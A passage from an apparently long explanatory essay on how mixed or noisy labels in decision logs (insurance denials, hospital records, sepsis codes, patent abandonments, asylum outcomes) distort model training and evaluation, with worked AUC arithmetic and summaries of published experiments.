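Model 2 scores best on all three measures when tested against recorded denials. But it predicts the target no better than chance, because it flags 10 percent of the failing claims and 10 percent of the sound ones. A developer who chose between the models by testing them on past denials would therefore pick Model 2, even though its flags carry no information about the patient's need for care.

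For Model 1 the differences follow simple rules because its flags are unrelated to clerical faults. Recorded precision is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.49, the same formula as for r, so the mixed label makes the model look more precise than it is. The mixed label also makes recall look lower than it is. Only 26 percent of the recorded denials are claims that would fail on the merits, so a model that flagged just those 500 claims would have a recorded recall of at most 26 percent, even though it would be perfect.

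#### What happens to AUC

Developers often report the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC has the advantage of not depending on a cutoff.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the relationship between the two AUCs. Let α be the share of recorded positives that are really negative and β the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. Then

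recorded AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

In the example, α is 1,425/1,925, or 0.74, and β is zero. Suppose the full scores behind Model 1's flags have a true AUC of 0.90. About 26 percent of recorded denials are claims that would fail on the merits, and each of these outscores a random paid claim with probability 0.90, on average. The other 74 percent are sound claims, which outscore a random paid claim with probability 0.50. The recorded AUC is therefore 0.26 × 0.90 + 0.74 × 0.50, or 0.60. A model with a true AUC of 1.00 would have a recorded AUC of 0.63.

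So a recorded AUC of 0.60 could belong to an excellent model. Under class-conditional noise, the recorded AUC still ranks models correctly, because it always rises with the true one. Sampling error matters more, though, because the developer has to divide the recorded AUC's excess over 0.5 by 0.26 to recover the true AUC. This turns an uncertainty of 0.01 in the recorded figure into nearly 0.04.

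Menon and colleagues also show that *balanced error*, the average of the error rates on positive and negative cases, has the same property. They give strong evidence that it is essentially the only measure based on error rates that a developer can optimize without knowing the noise rates. AUC has the property too, because it is an average of balanced errors over many cutoffs. Calculating true precision or recall from the recorded values requires estimates of α and β, using methods described later.

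The formula for AUC assumes that the sound claims among the recorded denials are a random draw from all sound claims. Feature-dependent noise breaks this assumption. Suppose a model detects clerical faults perfectly, perhaps because the extract includes a field for missing information, and gives all other claims the same score. Its recorded AUC would be 0.89, because it ranks 1,500 of the 1,925 recorded denials above every paid claim and ties on the rest. Its AUC for the target would be 0.50. By recorded AUC, this model would look far better than one with a true AUC of 0.90.

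#### Leaving the clerical rejections out of the test

If the data have reason codes, a developer can limit the test to claims that reached the merits. Model 1 flags 340 of the 425 claims that were then refused, so its measured recall is 80 percent. That estimate is correct because clerical faults in this example are independent of the merits, but the developer of a real system wouldn't know whether they were.

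Without the assumption, any of the 1,500 clerical rejections might have passed or failed on the merits. Model 1 flags 150 of them. If those 150 would all have failed and the other 1,350 would all have passed, its recall is 490 out of 575, or 85 percent. If the 150 would all have passed and the 1,350 would all have failed, its recall is 340 out of 1,775, or 19 percent. Precision has a narrower range, from 34 to 49 percent, because it depends only on the 1,000 claims that the model flagged. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that accuracy measured on observed outcomes alone may be overstated where it matters most. For an insurer, that would be among the claims with the worst paperwork.

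### When the recorded outcome is the target

A mixed label does no harm when the aim is to predict the recorded outcome itself, as when a clinic's billing office wants to predict payment. The clinic then needs r, and the label has no noise because the proxy is the target. Tests against past records are also valid, as long as the insurer keeps recording the same events as denials. If it began to return incomplete claims without denying them, the value of a in the record would fall and the old scores would be too high.

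The clinic can use the ranking to decide which forms to check. Correcting every clerical fault lowers the chance of denial from 0.314 to 0.02 for case A, but only from 0.24 to 0.20 for case B. An employee with time to check only one form should choose A, which also ranks higher under the mixed label.

This works less well for a claim with a = 0.05 and m = 0.50. Its recorded score is 0.525, the highest of the three, but perfecting the form would lower the chance of denial by only 2.5 percentage points. The clinic's employee should gather medical evidence instead, but would need separate estimates of a and m to know that. Choosing what to do about a likely denial can therefore require the reason codes, even though the mixed label is enough to predict the recorded outcome.

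## Experiments with wrong and corrected labels

In theory, random errors in a label do little harm in training but distort test results, while errors that follow a pattern harm both training and testing. Researchers can check these predictions by changing the labels and keeping everything else the same.

### Diabetes records at a Dublin hospital

The Coombe Hospital in Dublin records gestational diabetes in two places. In the main electronic record, staff pick "diabetes developed during pregnancy" from a list. The diabetes team keeps a separate database, which it updates daily as the laboratory confirms new cases. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 37,651 records from 2018 to 2022, using the team's database as the reference standard.

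| | In the team's database | Not in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as diabetes | 3,388 | 771 | 4,159 |
| Not recorded | 564 | 32,928 | 33,492 |
| Total | 3,952 | 33,699 | 37,651 |

The main record had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 81 percent and a sensitivity of 86 percent. The sources disagreed on only 3.5 percent of records, but those include nearly a fifth of the recorded diagnoses. The record was least reliable in 2020, when its PPV fell to 70 percent. Ireland's health service had adopted shorter substitutes for the usual two-hour glucose test during the pandemic, so a recorded diagnosis probably meant something different that year. Germaine and colleagues left 2020 out of their models.

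The experiment used a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict diabetes from 79 facts known around the 12th week of pregnancy. One version was trained on the raw record and another on "validated" labels. The table gives the AUC and the *average precision*, which is precision averaged over all cutoffs.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | Validated labels | 0.817 | 0.451 |
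| Validated labels | Validated labels | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated labels | Raw labels | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Training on cleaner labels made no difference, and the AUC changed by at most 0.004 with three other types of model. Testing on raw labels barely changed the AUC but lowered average precision by about an eighth.

Germaine and colleagues validated the labels by removing the records on which the two sources disagreed, without correcting any labels. The score of 0.817 therefore applies to women on whose diagnosis the sources agreed, who may be easier to classify than the rest.

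The small drop in AUC also suggests that the disputes were not random. If the women with a disputed diagnosis had been a random draw from those without diabetes, the formula from Menon and colleagues would put the AUC on raw labels at about 0.76. The actual figure was 0.814, so these women must have scored higher than women with no recorded diagnosis roughly 80 percent of the time, nearly as often as confirmed cases did. Either the team's database missed some real cases, or the women wrongly recorded as having diabetes resembled real cases. Both would help explain why the disputed records did no harm in training. Germaine and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that 3.5 percent is too few records to matter.

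To test the effect of more errors, the researchers changed a random share of the validated labels, up to 90 percent in each direction, and trained 100 models on the altered labels. Performance declined gradually, and false diagnoses did more damage than missed ones, probably mainly because diabetes is uncommon. About 12 in every 100 women in the validated data had it, so mislabeling a tenth of the healthy women adds about 9 false diagnoses to the 12 real ones, while mislabeling a tenth of the real cases changes only about one label. A mixed denial label also contains false positives, the type of error that did more damage here.

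Errors in the test labels had a larger effect. By Menon and colleagues' formula, randomly mislabeling a tenth of the healthy women as diabetic would lower the measured AUC from 0.817 to about 0.68, although the model had not changed. Average precision fell and then rose as more healthy women were mislabeled. With 90 percent of them mislabeled, about 91 percent of the test set counts as diabetic, so even random guesses would have an average precision of about 0.91.

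Older experiments with medical images cited by Germaine and colleagues also found that models tolerate many wrong training labels, though not always. In one, the average AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78 as the share of wrong labels rose from 10 to 40 percent. In another, 30 percent label noise lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 64.1 percent.

The Dublin results are weak evidence about insurance denials. Germaine and colleagues note that they studied one hospital and that real errors may not occur at random. The share of misleading labels was also higher in the Massachusetts claims, where about 39 of every 40 denials did not rest on a clinical judgment. Mislabeling 90 percent of the healthy women in Dublin would make only 87 percent of the diagnoses false.

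### Errors concentrated in one group

Other researchers have put the errors into a single group of cases and varied how easily a model could recognize that group. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, used about 192,000 mammograms taken on three manufacturers' machines. A neural network learned to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. In one group at a time, the researchers relabeled 30 percent of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as "not dense". They tested the models against the original labels.

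In one version of the experiment, the affected group was a random third of the images, which a model could identify no better than by chance. In the other versions, it was all the images from one manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. The table gives the sensitivity for dense tissue within the affected group. The last two columns differ in which labels the researchers used to choose the model's cutoff.

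| Affected group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and in choosing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

In the random third, roughly 9 percent of all dense images had a wrong label, and sensitivity fell by less than one point. In the Fujifilm case, only about 0.7 percent of dense images had a wrong label, but sensitivity fell by 17 points for that manufacturer and barely changed for the other two. Because Fujifilm supplied so few of the images, the drop would hardly have changed overall accuracy.

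Wrong labels did the most harm when Stanley and colleagues also used them to set the cutoff. They chose the cutoff at which the model would flag 10 percent of the images labeled "not dense". The mislabeled images showed dense tissue, so the model tended to give them high scores, and they counted as false alarms. Keeping false alarms at 10 percent then required a stricter cutoff, which lowered sensitivity for Hologic from 0.898 to 0.518. With the random third, errors that did almost no harm in training lowered sensitivity by 8 points once they affected the cutoff.

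*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar experiment on several medical image datasets, with 25 percent of one group's positive cases mislabeled. Accuracy on clean test data did not fall significantly when the model could not easily tell the groups apart. When it could, accuracy fell for the affected group, and the drop was larger the easier the group was to recognize.

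Ceccon and colleagues also experimented on tabular data, which is closer to insurance claims than images are. They took people from a disadvantaged group whose true outcome was favorable, such as a good credit risk, and labeled some of them as unfavorable. A clerical rejection likewise gives a sound claim an unfavorable label. They tested the models on data without these changes. The table gives four of their comparisons. The "gap" is how much less often the model identified a favorable outcome in the disadvantaged group than in the other group.

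| Dataset and groups | AUC for guessing the group from the inputs | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000, by gender) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German (good credit risk, by age) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas (no new offense, by race) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employed, by race) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

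The gap between the groups grew most where the inputs revealed group membership. Wrong labels can do harm even when the gap is small. In Folktables, the model recognized fewer favorable outcomes in both groups as the number of wrong labels increased, as the theory predicts for groups that a model can't tell apart.

More data from the affected group did not help. With 20 percent of that group's favorable labels changed, Ceccon and colleagues compared training on the whole group with leaving it out. Leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most differences were no larger than the variation between runs. An insurer might likewise gain little by adding more claims from understaffed clinics if the clerical rejections were still labeled "denied".

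An insurer's claims usually identify the provider, so a model could probably recognize a clinic with poor paperwork about as easily as the neural network recognized a manufacturer. If so, the worst rows in these tables are the relevant ones. But the researchers chose where to add errors and how many, so the experiments can't show how strong the pattern is in real denials.

The source of label errors may matter as well as their number. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, damaged inputs, such as by blurring an image or deleting entries from a table, and had a pool of models label the damaged versions. When they tried training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, two popular ones, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways they had not when less reliable labelers made a similar number of errors. A developer who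 knows only that 15 percent of the labels are wrong therefore can't assume that a method that worked in tests at that error rate will work on those labels.

Random errors can also matter to individuals even when average accuracy hardly changes. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) trained models on noisy versions of clinical datasets and found that a little noise exposes many more people to a "lottery of mistakes". If the errors can only turn positives into negatives, any recorded negative might be wrong, and nobody can tell which ones are. With a mixed label, these negatives are the denials.

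These experiments confirm that patterned errors in labels do harm in training, but they provide less evidence about their effect in testing. Stanley and colleagues showed that wrong labels can lead to a bad cutoff, but none of the experiments checked whether patterned errors in a test set would make a developer choose the worse of two models, as happened in the arithmetic example of Models 1 and 2.

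### Billing codes and clinical criteria for sepsis

Sepsis can be labeled from billing codes or from clinical criteria, which allows the two kinds of label to be compared for one condition. The ideal experiment would train the same model on each label for the same patients and test both versions against reviewed charts. Published work comes close to this but doesn't do it exactly.

Billing codes for sepsis miss many cases. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* reports that only 30.7 percent of severe cases had the correct code. Hospitals were more likely to code sicker patients correctly, and if the chart did not use the word "sepsis", the chance of a code was 5.5 percent. A model trained on these codes could learn to predict which patients' doctors write the word. The measured rate of sepsis also depends on which codes are counted. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative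 data* (Vogel and Cordier, 2025) examined about 2.6 million Swiss hospital stays and found a rate of 2.4 percent using codes that name sepsis and 6.6 percent using a combination of infection and organ failure codes.

Models can nevertheless score better against billing codes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, which pooled results from many studies, found higher average AUCs in studies that used billing codes as labels. It suggests that the codes mark a later stage, when a clinician has confirmed the disease, while Sepsis-3, a set of clinical criteria, picks up earlier physical signs that are harder to predict. The higher scores therefore don't show that billing codes make better labels. The pooled studies also had different patients and models, so the gap may not come from the labels alone.

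In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on Sepsis-3 and tested the same predictions, for 198,494 hospital visits, against three sepsis definitions. All three definitions use clinical records, not billing codes. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same measure as average precision.

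| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing the sepsis definition moved the AUC by up to 0.09, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. The model also had a higher AUC against SEP-1 than against the definition it was trained on, so a high AUC doesn't show that a model was trained on the right target. Part of the difference in AUC comes from which patients each definition can include. Among 135,163 visits that ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition and six met the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

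*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of a widely used model from Epic, a company that sells hospital record software, on 227,091 visits. Measured against Sepsis-3, the old version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems, and the new one from 0.82 to 0.92. Wong and colleagues list "nonclinical outcome labels" among the likely faults of the old version. Epic changed the labels in the new version, but it also switched to a more flexible type of model and let each site retrain it on local data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

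Clinical criteria have this problem too. The version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used counts patients as septic only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics for them, so it labels untreated patients negative, like the untested patients Chang and colleagues describe.

Labels from billing codes may also become outdated faster than labels from laboratory values. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, sepsis and delirium were labeled with discharge codes, and the predicted risks for both drifted away from the observed rates over time. The researchers suspect that changes in coding practice caused the drift, since their kidney injury model used a rule based on laboratory values, but they did not test this.

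In real records, the errors can follow a pattern that a model could learn. Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, checked codes for heart attacks and related emergencies in 619,599 emergency visits. The codes had a sensitivity of 94.4 percent and a positive predictive value of 72.4 percent. In 80 percent of the false positives, doctors had suspected the condition and then ruled it out. Amponsah and colleagues consider the codes suitable for training a screening model, where missing a case is worse than a false alarm. The codes would be less suitable for training a model meant to confirm the diagnosis, because it could learn to flag patients whom doctors had suspected and cleared.

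### Merged and separated denial codes

There seems to be no published experiment that trains one model on merged denial codes and another on separate ones. *Deep Claim* (2020) used data that might have allowed it, about 2.9 million claim records from two American health systems, with the payers' reason codes. The researchers labeled a claim as denied if it had any of the most frequent denial codes, 14 for one system and 20 for the other. The health systems had disclosed their typical denial rates but not which codes they counted, so the researchers compiled the lists themselves and checked them with the health systems. The resulting denial rates were 14.3 and 12.2 percent. Merging the codes suited their aim of predicting the payer's response.

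Separating the codes would be easy in such data, but testing the resulting model would be harder. Each model would do best on the kind of label it was trained on, so a fair comparison needs claims that a reviewer has judged on the merits, including some that the insurer rejected for clerical reasons. HHS OIG's review of Medicare Advantage denials produced such judgments, but for only 430 cases, none of them approvals.

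## Research datasets built from decision logs

To turn a decision log into a dataset, a researcher has to write a rule that labels each disposition. Published datasets of insurance claims, patent applications and immigration cases use very different rules, sometimes for the same records. Most of the researchers give a reason for their rule, often a good one for the question they were studying, but the same labels can give misleading results for a different question.

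### Insurance claims

Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, built a model to warn billing offices about lines that an insurer is likely to refuse. Their data came from one American payer and covered 678,881 lines billed between 2017 and 2024. None of the file's 96 fields recorded the outcome, so the researchers had to define a denial themselves, as any line with a reason code. By that rule, 31.9 percent of lines were denials.

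Jadoon and colleagues also tried counting only lines with a denial amount above zero. The two rules gave different labels for 9.2 percent of lines, all of which had a reason code but no dollar amount. They kept these lines as denials "in the operational sense", which is reasonable for a billing office that has to respond to the code. But nearly three in ten of their positive labels depend on this choice, and under the other rule the denial rate would have been about 23 percent. Reason codes on paid lines probably didn't inflate the count much, since two-thirds of the lines have no code and the most common codes all explain refusals.

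| Code | Meaning | Share of denials | Kind of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Missing information | 11.8% | Clerical |
| B9 | Patient enrolled in a hospice | 8.0% | Eligibility |
| 97 | Payment included in that for another service | 7.2% | Billing rule |
| 109 | Wrong payer | 6.6% | Clerical or eligibility |
| 96 | Non-covered charge | 4.3% | Merits, under the coverage rules |

None of these five codes requires anyone to judge whether the patient needed the care. Code 50, for medical necessity, is not among them, so it must account for less than 4.3 percent of denials.

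The model's AUC was 0.865 on 139,615 lines from claims created after those in the training data. This measures how well the model predicts the payer's recorded response, which combines clerical failures and merits denials as in the formula for the recorded denial rate. It provides almost no information about medical need. If the model could not recognize unnecessary care at all, so that lines with code 50 outscored other lines only half the time, the remaining denials would need an average AUC of only 0.88 to bring the overall figure to 0.865.

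Part of the AUC may also come from differences in denial rates between types of coverage. The payer denied 59.6 percent of Medicaid lines and 25.9 percent of Medicare lines, so a model given only the type of coverage would rank many denied lines above paid ones.

The inputs that mattered most were the total charge on the claim, the delay before the clinic submitted it, the line's share of the total and the number of lines. Two of the model's mistakes show how it used them. It gave a score of 0.62 to a line that made up 4.3 percent of a $605 claim, because payers often refuse small lines on larger claims, treating them as part of another service, but the payer paid this one. It gave a score of 0.28 to a line on a $200 claim, which the payer refused because the clinic had submitted the claim 276 days late.

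Jadoon and colleagues found that leaving out the four inputs that describe the provider made no difference to their model's performance, which is some evidence that a model trained on denials does not mainly learn to recognize clinics with poor paperwork. But the data covered only 123 providers. When they withheld 24 of them from training, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.677 for those providers, compared with 0.777 in the main test. The model had probably learned habits of particular practices through its other inputs, although this measure also depends on how often the payer denies the withheld providers' claims.

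The label is good for its intended use, since a false alarm leads someone to check a form again and nobody loses care. Jadoon and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the reason code. Its first guess was right for 27 percent of denied lines, and the right code was among its first three guesses for 50 percent. They point out that a billing office doesn't need a model for hospice enrollment, since it can look that up before submitting the claim.

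#### Claims approved on appeal

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained a language model called NYUTron on 7.25 million clinical notes from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. One of its tasks was to predict from a doctor's admission note whether the insurer would deny the claim. The positive label covered claims that the insurer denied and then either denied again or approved on appeal. NYUTron's AUC on this task was 0.872.

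The label matches the stated task, which was to predict whether the insurer would initially deny the claim. Initial denials matter to a hospital even when they are overturned, because it still has to write the appeal. Jiang and colleagues also made a second version of the dataset in which a claim counts as denied only if the insurer still refused it after appeal. A stay that the insurer refused and later paid for is therefore labeled a denial in the first version and an approval in the second, although the input is the same doctor's note. Neither version directly measures medical need, since an appeal can succeed because the hospital sent a missing document.

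The published definition doesn't cover denials that the hospital didn't appeal. If the records contained any, the dataset must either count them as approvals or omit them.

These labels may contain fewer clerical rejections than most. The hospital's system recorded the outcomes as "adverse determination" and "favorable determination", and American insurers generally use "adverse determination" for a refusal on medical grounds. This might help explain why the doctor's note predicted denials better than a model that used twelve facts such as the patient's age, insurer and provider.

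### Patent applications

A patent examiner who objects to an application explains the objections to the applicant in an *office action*. The applicant can respond by arguing or by amending the claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent would cover), even after a "final" rejection. When an application fails, the log therefore usually shows that the applicant stopped replying, rather than a refusal that ended the case.

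Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2022), in *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset*, collected 4.5 million applications filed at the US patent office between 2004 and 2018. They labeled an application "rejected" if the examiner had issued at least one rejection and the applicant had then abandoned it. They explain that patent law does not clearly define absolute rejection, so any label for it is a convention. Requiring a prior rejection is sensible because it avoids counting applications abandoned before an examiner had objected to anything.

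The "rejected" label still covers applicants who agreed with the examiner, ran out of money, or dropped the product. An applicant can also abandon one application and pursue the same invention in a later filing called a continuation. Suzgun and colleagues excluded continuations from their experiments to avoid duplicate documents, but the original could remain in the data as "rejected" even if the patent office granted the continuation.

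The "accepted" label also covers different outcomes. The dataset contains the text the applicant first submitted, but the label records what happened after any amendments. If an examiner refused the original claims and granted a much narrower set, the model would learn that the original claims were acceptable.

Models trained to predict these labels were right less than 64 percent of the time, on test sets where guessing would score 50 percent. Abandonment for reasons unrelated to patentability could explain some of the errors, but probably not most. If a fifth of the "rejected" applications had been as good as the accepted ones, a perfect judge of patentability would still have scored 90 percent. Mislabeling alone would lower that score to 64 percent only if 72 percent of the "rejected" applications had been as good as the accepted ones. Suzgun and colleagues also attribute the models' limits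 to their seeing only part of each application and none of the earlier inventions that an examiner compares it with.

#### Abandoned after approval

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar label in CreativePreferences, a collection of human judgments on 2.8 million texts. The collection's patent task is to predict from the claims and abstract whether an application was granted or abandoned. Spangher and colleagues found that about 3.3 percent of the abandoned applications had already received a *notice of allowance*, the patent office's statement that it is ready to grant the patent. An applicant can lose a patent at this stage by not paying the issue fee. They conclude that "abandoned" does not mean "examiner rejected".

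The dataset has 579,084 applications, half of them abandoned. About 9,500 of the abandoned applications, or 3.3 percent, have a label that contradicts the examiner's recorded view. The Harvard rule would not remove all of these, because an examiner can reject an application and then allow an amended version that the applicant abandons. This error rate is small, and the other abandoned applications are a bigger problem because the log doesn't show why the applicant stopped.

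The outcome also depended heavily on who examined the application. Spangher and colleagues scored each examiner by how often the other applications they examined were granted. This score alone predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.654 to 0.658 for simple text-based models. Examiners specialize, so part of the difference between them reflects the inventions they handle. But the average for the examiner's whole department had a lower AUC of 0.607, which suggests that examiners within a department also differ.

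In a separate test on later applications, a text model predicted grant or abandonment with an AUC of 0.653. It did worse at predicting two alternative outcomes: whether the examiner would allow the application at the first review (0.636) and whether the applicant would abandon it after two rounds (0.605).

#### Claims that the examiner never reached

CreativePreferences also labels individual claims within an application. A claim is positive if the examiner rejected it and negative otherwise. The aim was to test whether software could find the earlier patent that discloses an invention, so a negative label should mean that no such patent exists.

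Spangher and colleagues describe several other ways a claim could be labeled negative. The examiner may not have reached or searched it, may have rejected it in a later office action than the one in the sample, or may have rejected it in a document that the researchers' software misread. The positive labels also include rejections for unclear writing or unpatentable subject matter, which no earlier patent could explain. About 44 percent of the positive claims came with no reference that disclosed the invention.

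Other researchers avoid some of these problems by labeling each decision instead of the case's final outcome. *PatRe* (2026), a benchmark for writing and answering office actions, labels each office action separately. All of its applications received a notice of allowance, so labels based on final disposition would mark every one as accepted, even though 55 percent of the office actions were rejections. The labels also distinguish rejections from *Ex parte Quayle* actions, in which the examiner finds the claims allowable and asks only for corrections of form, so these requests aren't counted as denials on the merits. The drawback is that the dataset contains only rejections that applicants overcame.

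*PILOT-Bench* (2026) takes its labels from appeals against examiners' rejections and keeps only rulings on the merits, such as "affirmed", "reversed" and "affirmed in part". These labels are much closer to a judgment of patentability, but appealed cases are not a random sample.

### Immigration decisions

EOIR's table of asylum outcomes includes many cases that ended without a grant or a denial. Researchers who study differences between judges have treated these cases in opposite ways.

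*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) excluded asylum applications that were abandoned, withdrawn or closed for other reasons, which reduced its data from 269,756 cases to 140,428. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted such cases as denials. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) also keeps them but labels them "not granted".

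The grant rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The data cover applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014. Judges granted 29.6 percent and denied 10.3 percent. Applicants abandoned 6.4 percent and withdrew 17.5 percent, and the remaining 36.2 percent ended in other ways. The grant rate is therefore 30 percent across all cases but 74 percent across those a judge granted or denied.

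#### Why "not granted" can be the right label

Auerbach and Sobel study whether an applicant's chances depend on the judge. They use only *affirmative* applications, which people file with the immigration agency before the court assigns a judge, so the judge can't have influenced who applied. The judge may still influence who gives up, and dropping the cases of people who gave up would hide that influence.

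Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar applicants. The first has a reputation for severity, so 40 applicants withdraw, and the judge grants asylum to 30 of the other 60. None of the second judge's applicants withdraw, and 50 receive asylum. Both judges grant asylum in 50 percent of the cases they decide, but the applicants' real chances are the rates among all cases, which are 30 percent for the first judge and 50 percent for the second. For much the same reason, Auerbach and Sobel also credit each outcome to the judge who first received the case, even if another judge closed it.

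The label is less suitable for measuring whether judges agree about the merits. Auerbach and Sobel estimate that two eligible judges would reach the same result in 78.2 percent of cases, under what they consider a reasonable assumption about information missing from the records. They conclude that earlier criticism that the judges are partial is "largely unsubstantiated". But the estimate counts two judges as agreeing if one would deny asylum and the other would close the case. Some closures also result from government decisions that would have been the same before any judge, and these would raise measured agreement without showing that judges weigh evidence alike.

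A model meant to recognize refugees would do badly with this label, because about six in seven of its negative examples would be cases that no judge denied.

Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, analyzed nearly 6 million court proceedings and concluded that outcomes depend mostly on the political climate and the judge, "not the individual merits of the case". As they acknowledge, their data contain nothing about the merits, so they could show that outcomes vary with politics and between judges, but not how much the merits matter by comparison. They also removed pending cases, so the remaining cases from 2020 and 2021 were ones the courts had finished unusually fast.

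#### Criteria that the appeals office didn't decide

In *ImmigrationReason*, Afsharrad (2026) used language models to extract the findings from 12,375 written decisions of the Administrative Appeals Office, which reviews visa petitions refused by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). These decisions concern two visa categories for highly skilled workers and give more detail than a court's outcome code. Each category has several criteria, and the dataset records what the office decided about each one.

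| Finding | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | The office found the criterion satisfied | 8,139 | 18.0% |
| Not met | The office found it unsatisfied | 25,454 | 56.2% |
| Reserved | The office didn't decide, because another issue settled the appeal | 8,972 | 19.8% |
| Waived | The petitioner didn't raise it on appeal | 1,527 | 3.4% |
| Not addressed | Neither side discussed it | 1,198 | 2.6% |

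The appeals office marks a question "reserved" when it does not reach it. Afsharrad calculates that a scheme with only "met" and "not met" would miscategorize the 23 percent of findings that are reserved or waived. Adding those that nobody addressed raises the figure to 26 percent. If a developer labeled all three groups "not met", nearly a third of the "not met" labels would be for criteria that the office had never found unmet. The instructions to the extracting model explicitly forbid this labeling.

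The agency's form codes did not reliably show what a decision was about. Of 7,699 filings under the code for a *national interest waiver*, which excuses a skilled worker from needing a job offer, 5,238 (68 percent) included any substantive analysis of the waiver. The others concerned matters such as the petitioner's basic qualifications, the employer's ability to pay, or procedure. The paper's data card gives a lower total of 6,981 filings under the code, which would make the share 75 percent. With either total, a developer who selected waiver cases by form code would get many that were about something else.

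Other labels in the dataset need the same care. Afsharrad reports "reversal rates" from 36.0 percent for one USCIS office to 54.4 percent for another, but the appeals office sustained or sent back only 13 percent of all appeals. The rates probably count any disagreement with the original officer, even on one point in an appeal that the petitioner still lost. The summary figures also combine "dismissed" appeals, which failed on the merits, with "rejected" appeals, which the petitioner filed improperly. The full records list these separately, among 14 dispositions.

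#### Appeals sent back for another decision

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) uses decisions from the same appeals office to test how well language models apply written rules. Each of its 242 immigration cases is labeled "accepted" or "dismissed". It counts a *remand*, in which the office sends a case back for a new decision, as accepted on the grounds that the appeal has succeeded. But in a remand the office can't yet decide on the visa, typically because evidence is missing or the original office made a procedural error.

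Counting a remand as an accepted appeal is right if the label records whether the refusal was upheld, but a remand does not settle whether the person qualifies for the visa. In ImmigrationReason, remands outnumber outright wins by 975 to 674. At that ratio, about 70 of the 121 accepted cases in the benchmark would be remands, although the benchmark covers fewer years and more kinds of case, so its ratio may differ.

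Dou and colleagues gave the models the relevant law and a summary of the facts, but left out the office's reasoning because it would have revealed the answer. A model could correctly conclude from these facts that the petitioner had not proved their case and still be marked wrong, because the office had sent the case back over an error by the original officer. The researchers kept only decisions with separate sections for law, analysis and the final order. This probably removed many short procedural dismissals, so the "dismissed" label may be cleaner than the "accepted" one.

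### Training language models on verdicts

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, which scores text so that the language model can learn to write text that scores higher. They usually train the reward model on people's comparisons of texts. Spangher and colleagues instead use decisions that people had already made for other reasons, such as accepting a paper or granting a patent. They argue that newcomers to a field also learn its standards by watching what succeeds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to predict these decisions and compared it with models that used only written criteria or automatic checks.

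Training a reward model on patent outcomes depends more on the label than a billing office's forecast does. The reward model would treat abandonment as a sign of a bad application. A language model trained against it could then learn to imitate applicants who persist, such as companies with large legal budgets.

Label errors can also affect the comparison between models. Spangher and colleagues measure how much better the trained model predicts verdicts than the written criteria do, and they treat the difference as preference that people share but can't easily put into words. If abandonment for lack of money leaves traces in the text, the trained model can use them while criteria about the invention's quality can't, so the difference would include some of the label's errors. The researchers tested for many such confounding factors. They also withdrew an earlier comparison of this kind for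 patents, partly because the examiner's identity had distorted it.

#### Proposals that nobody read

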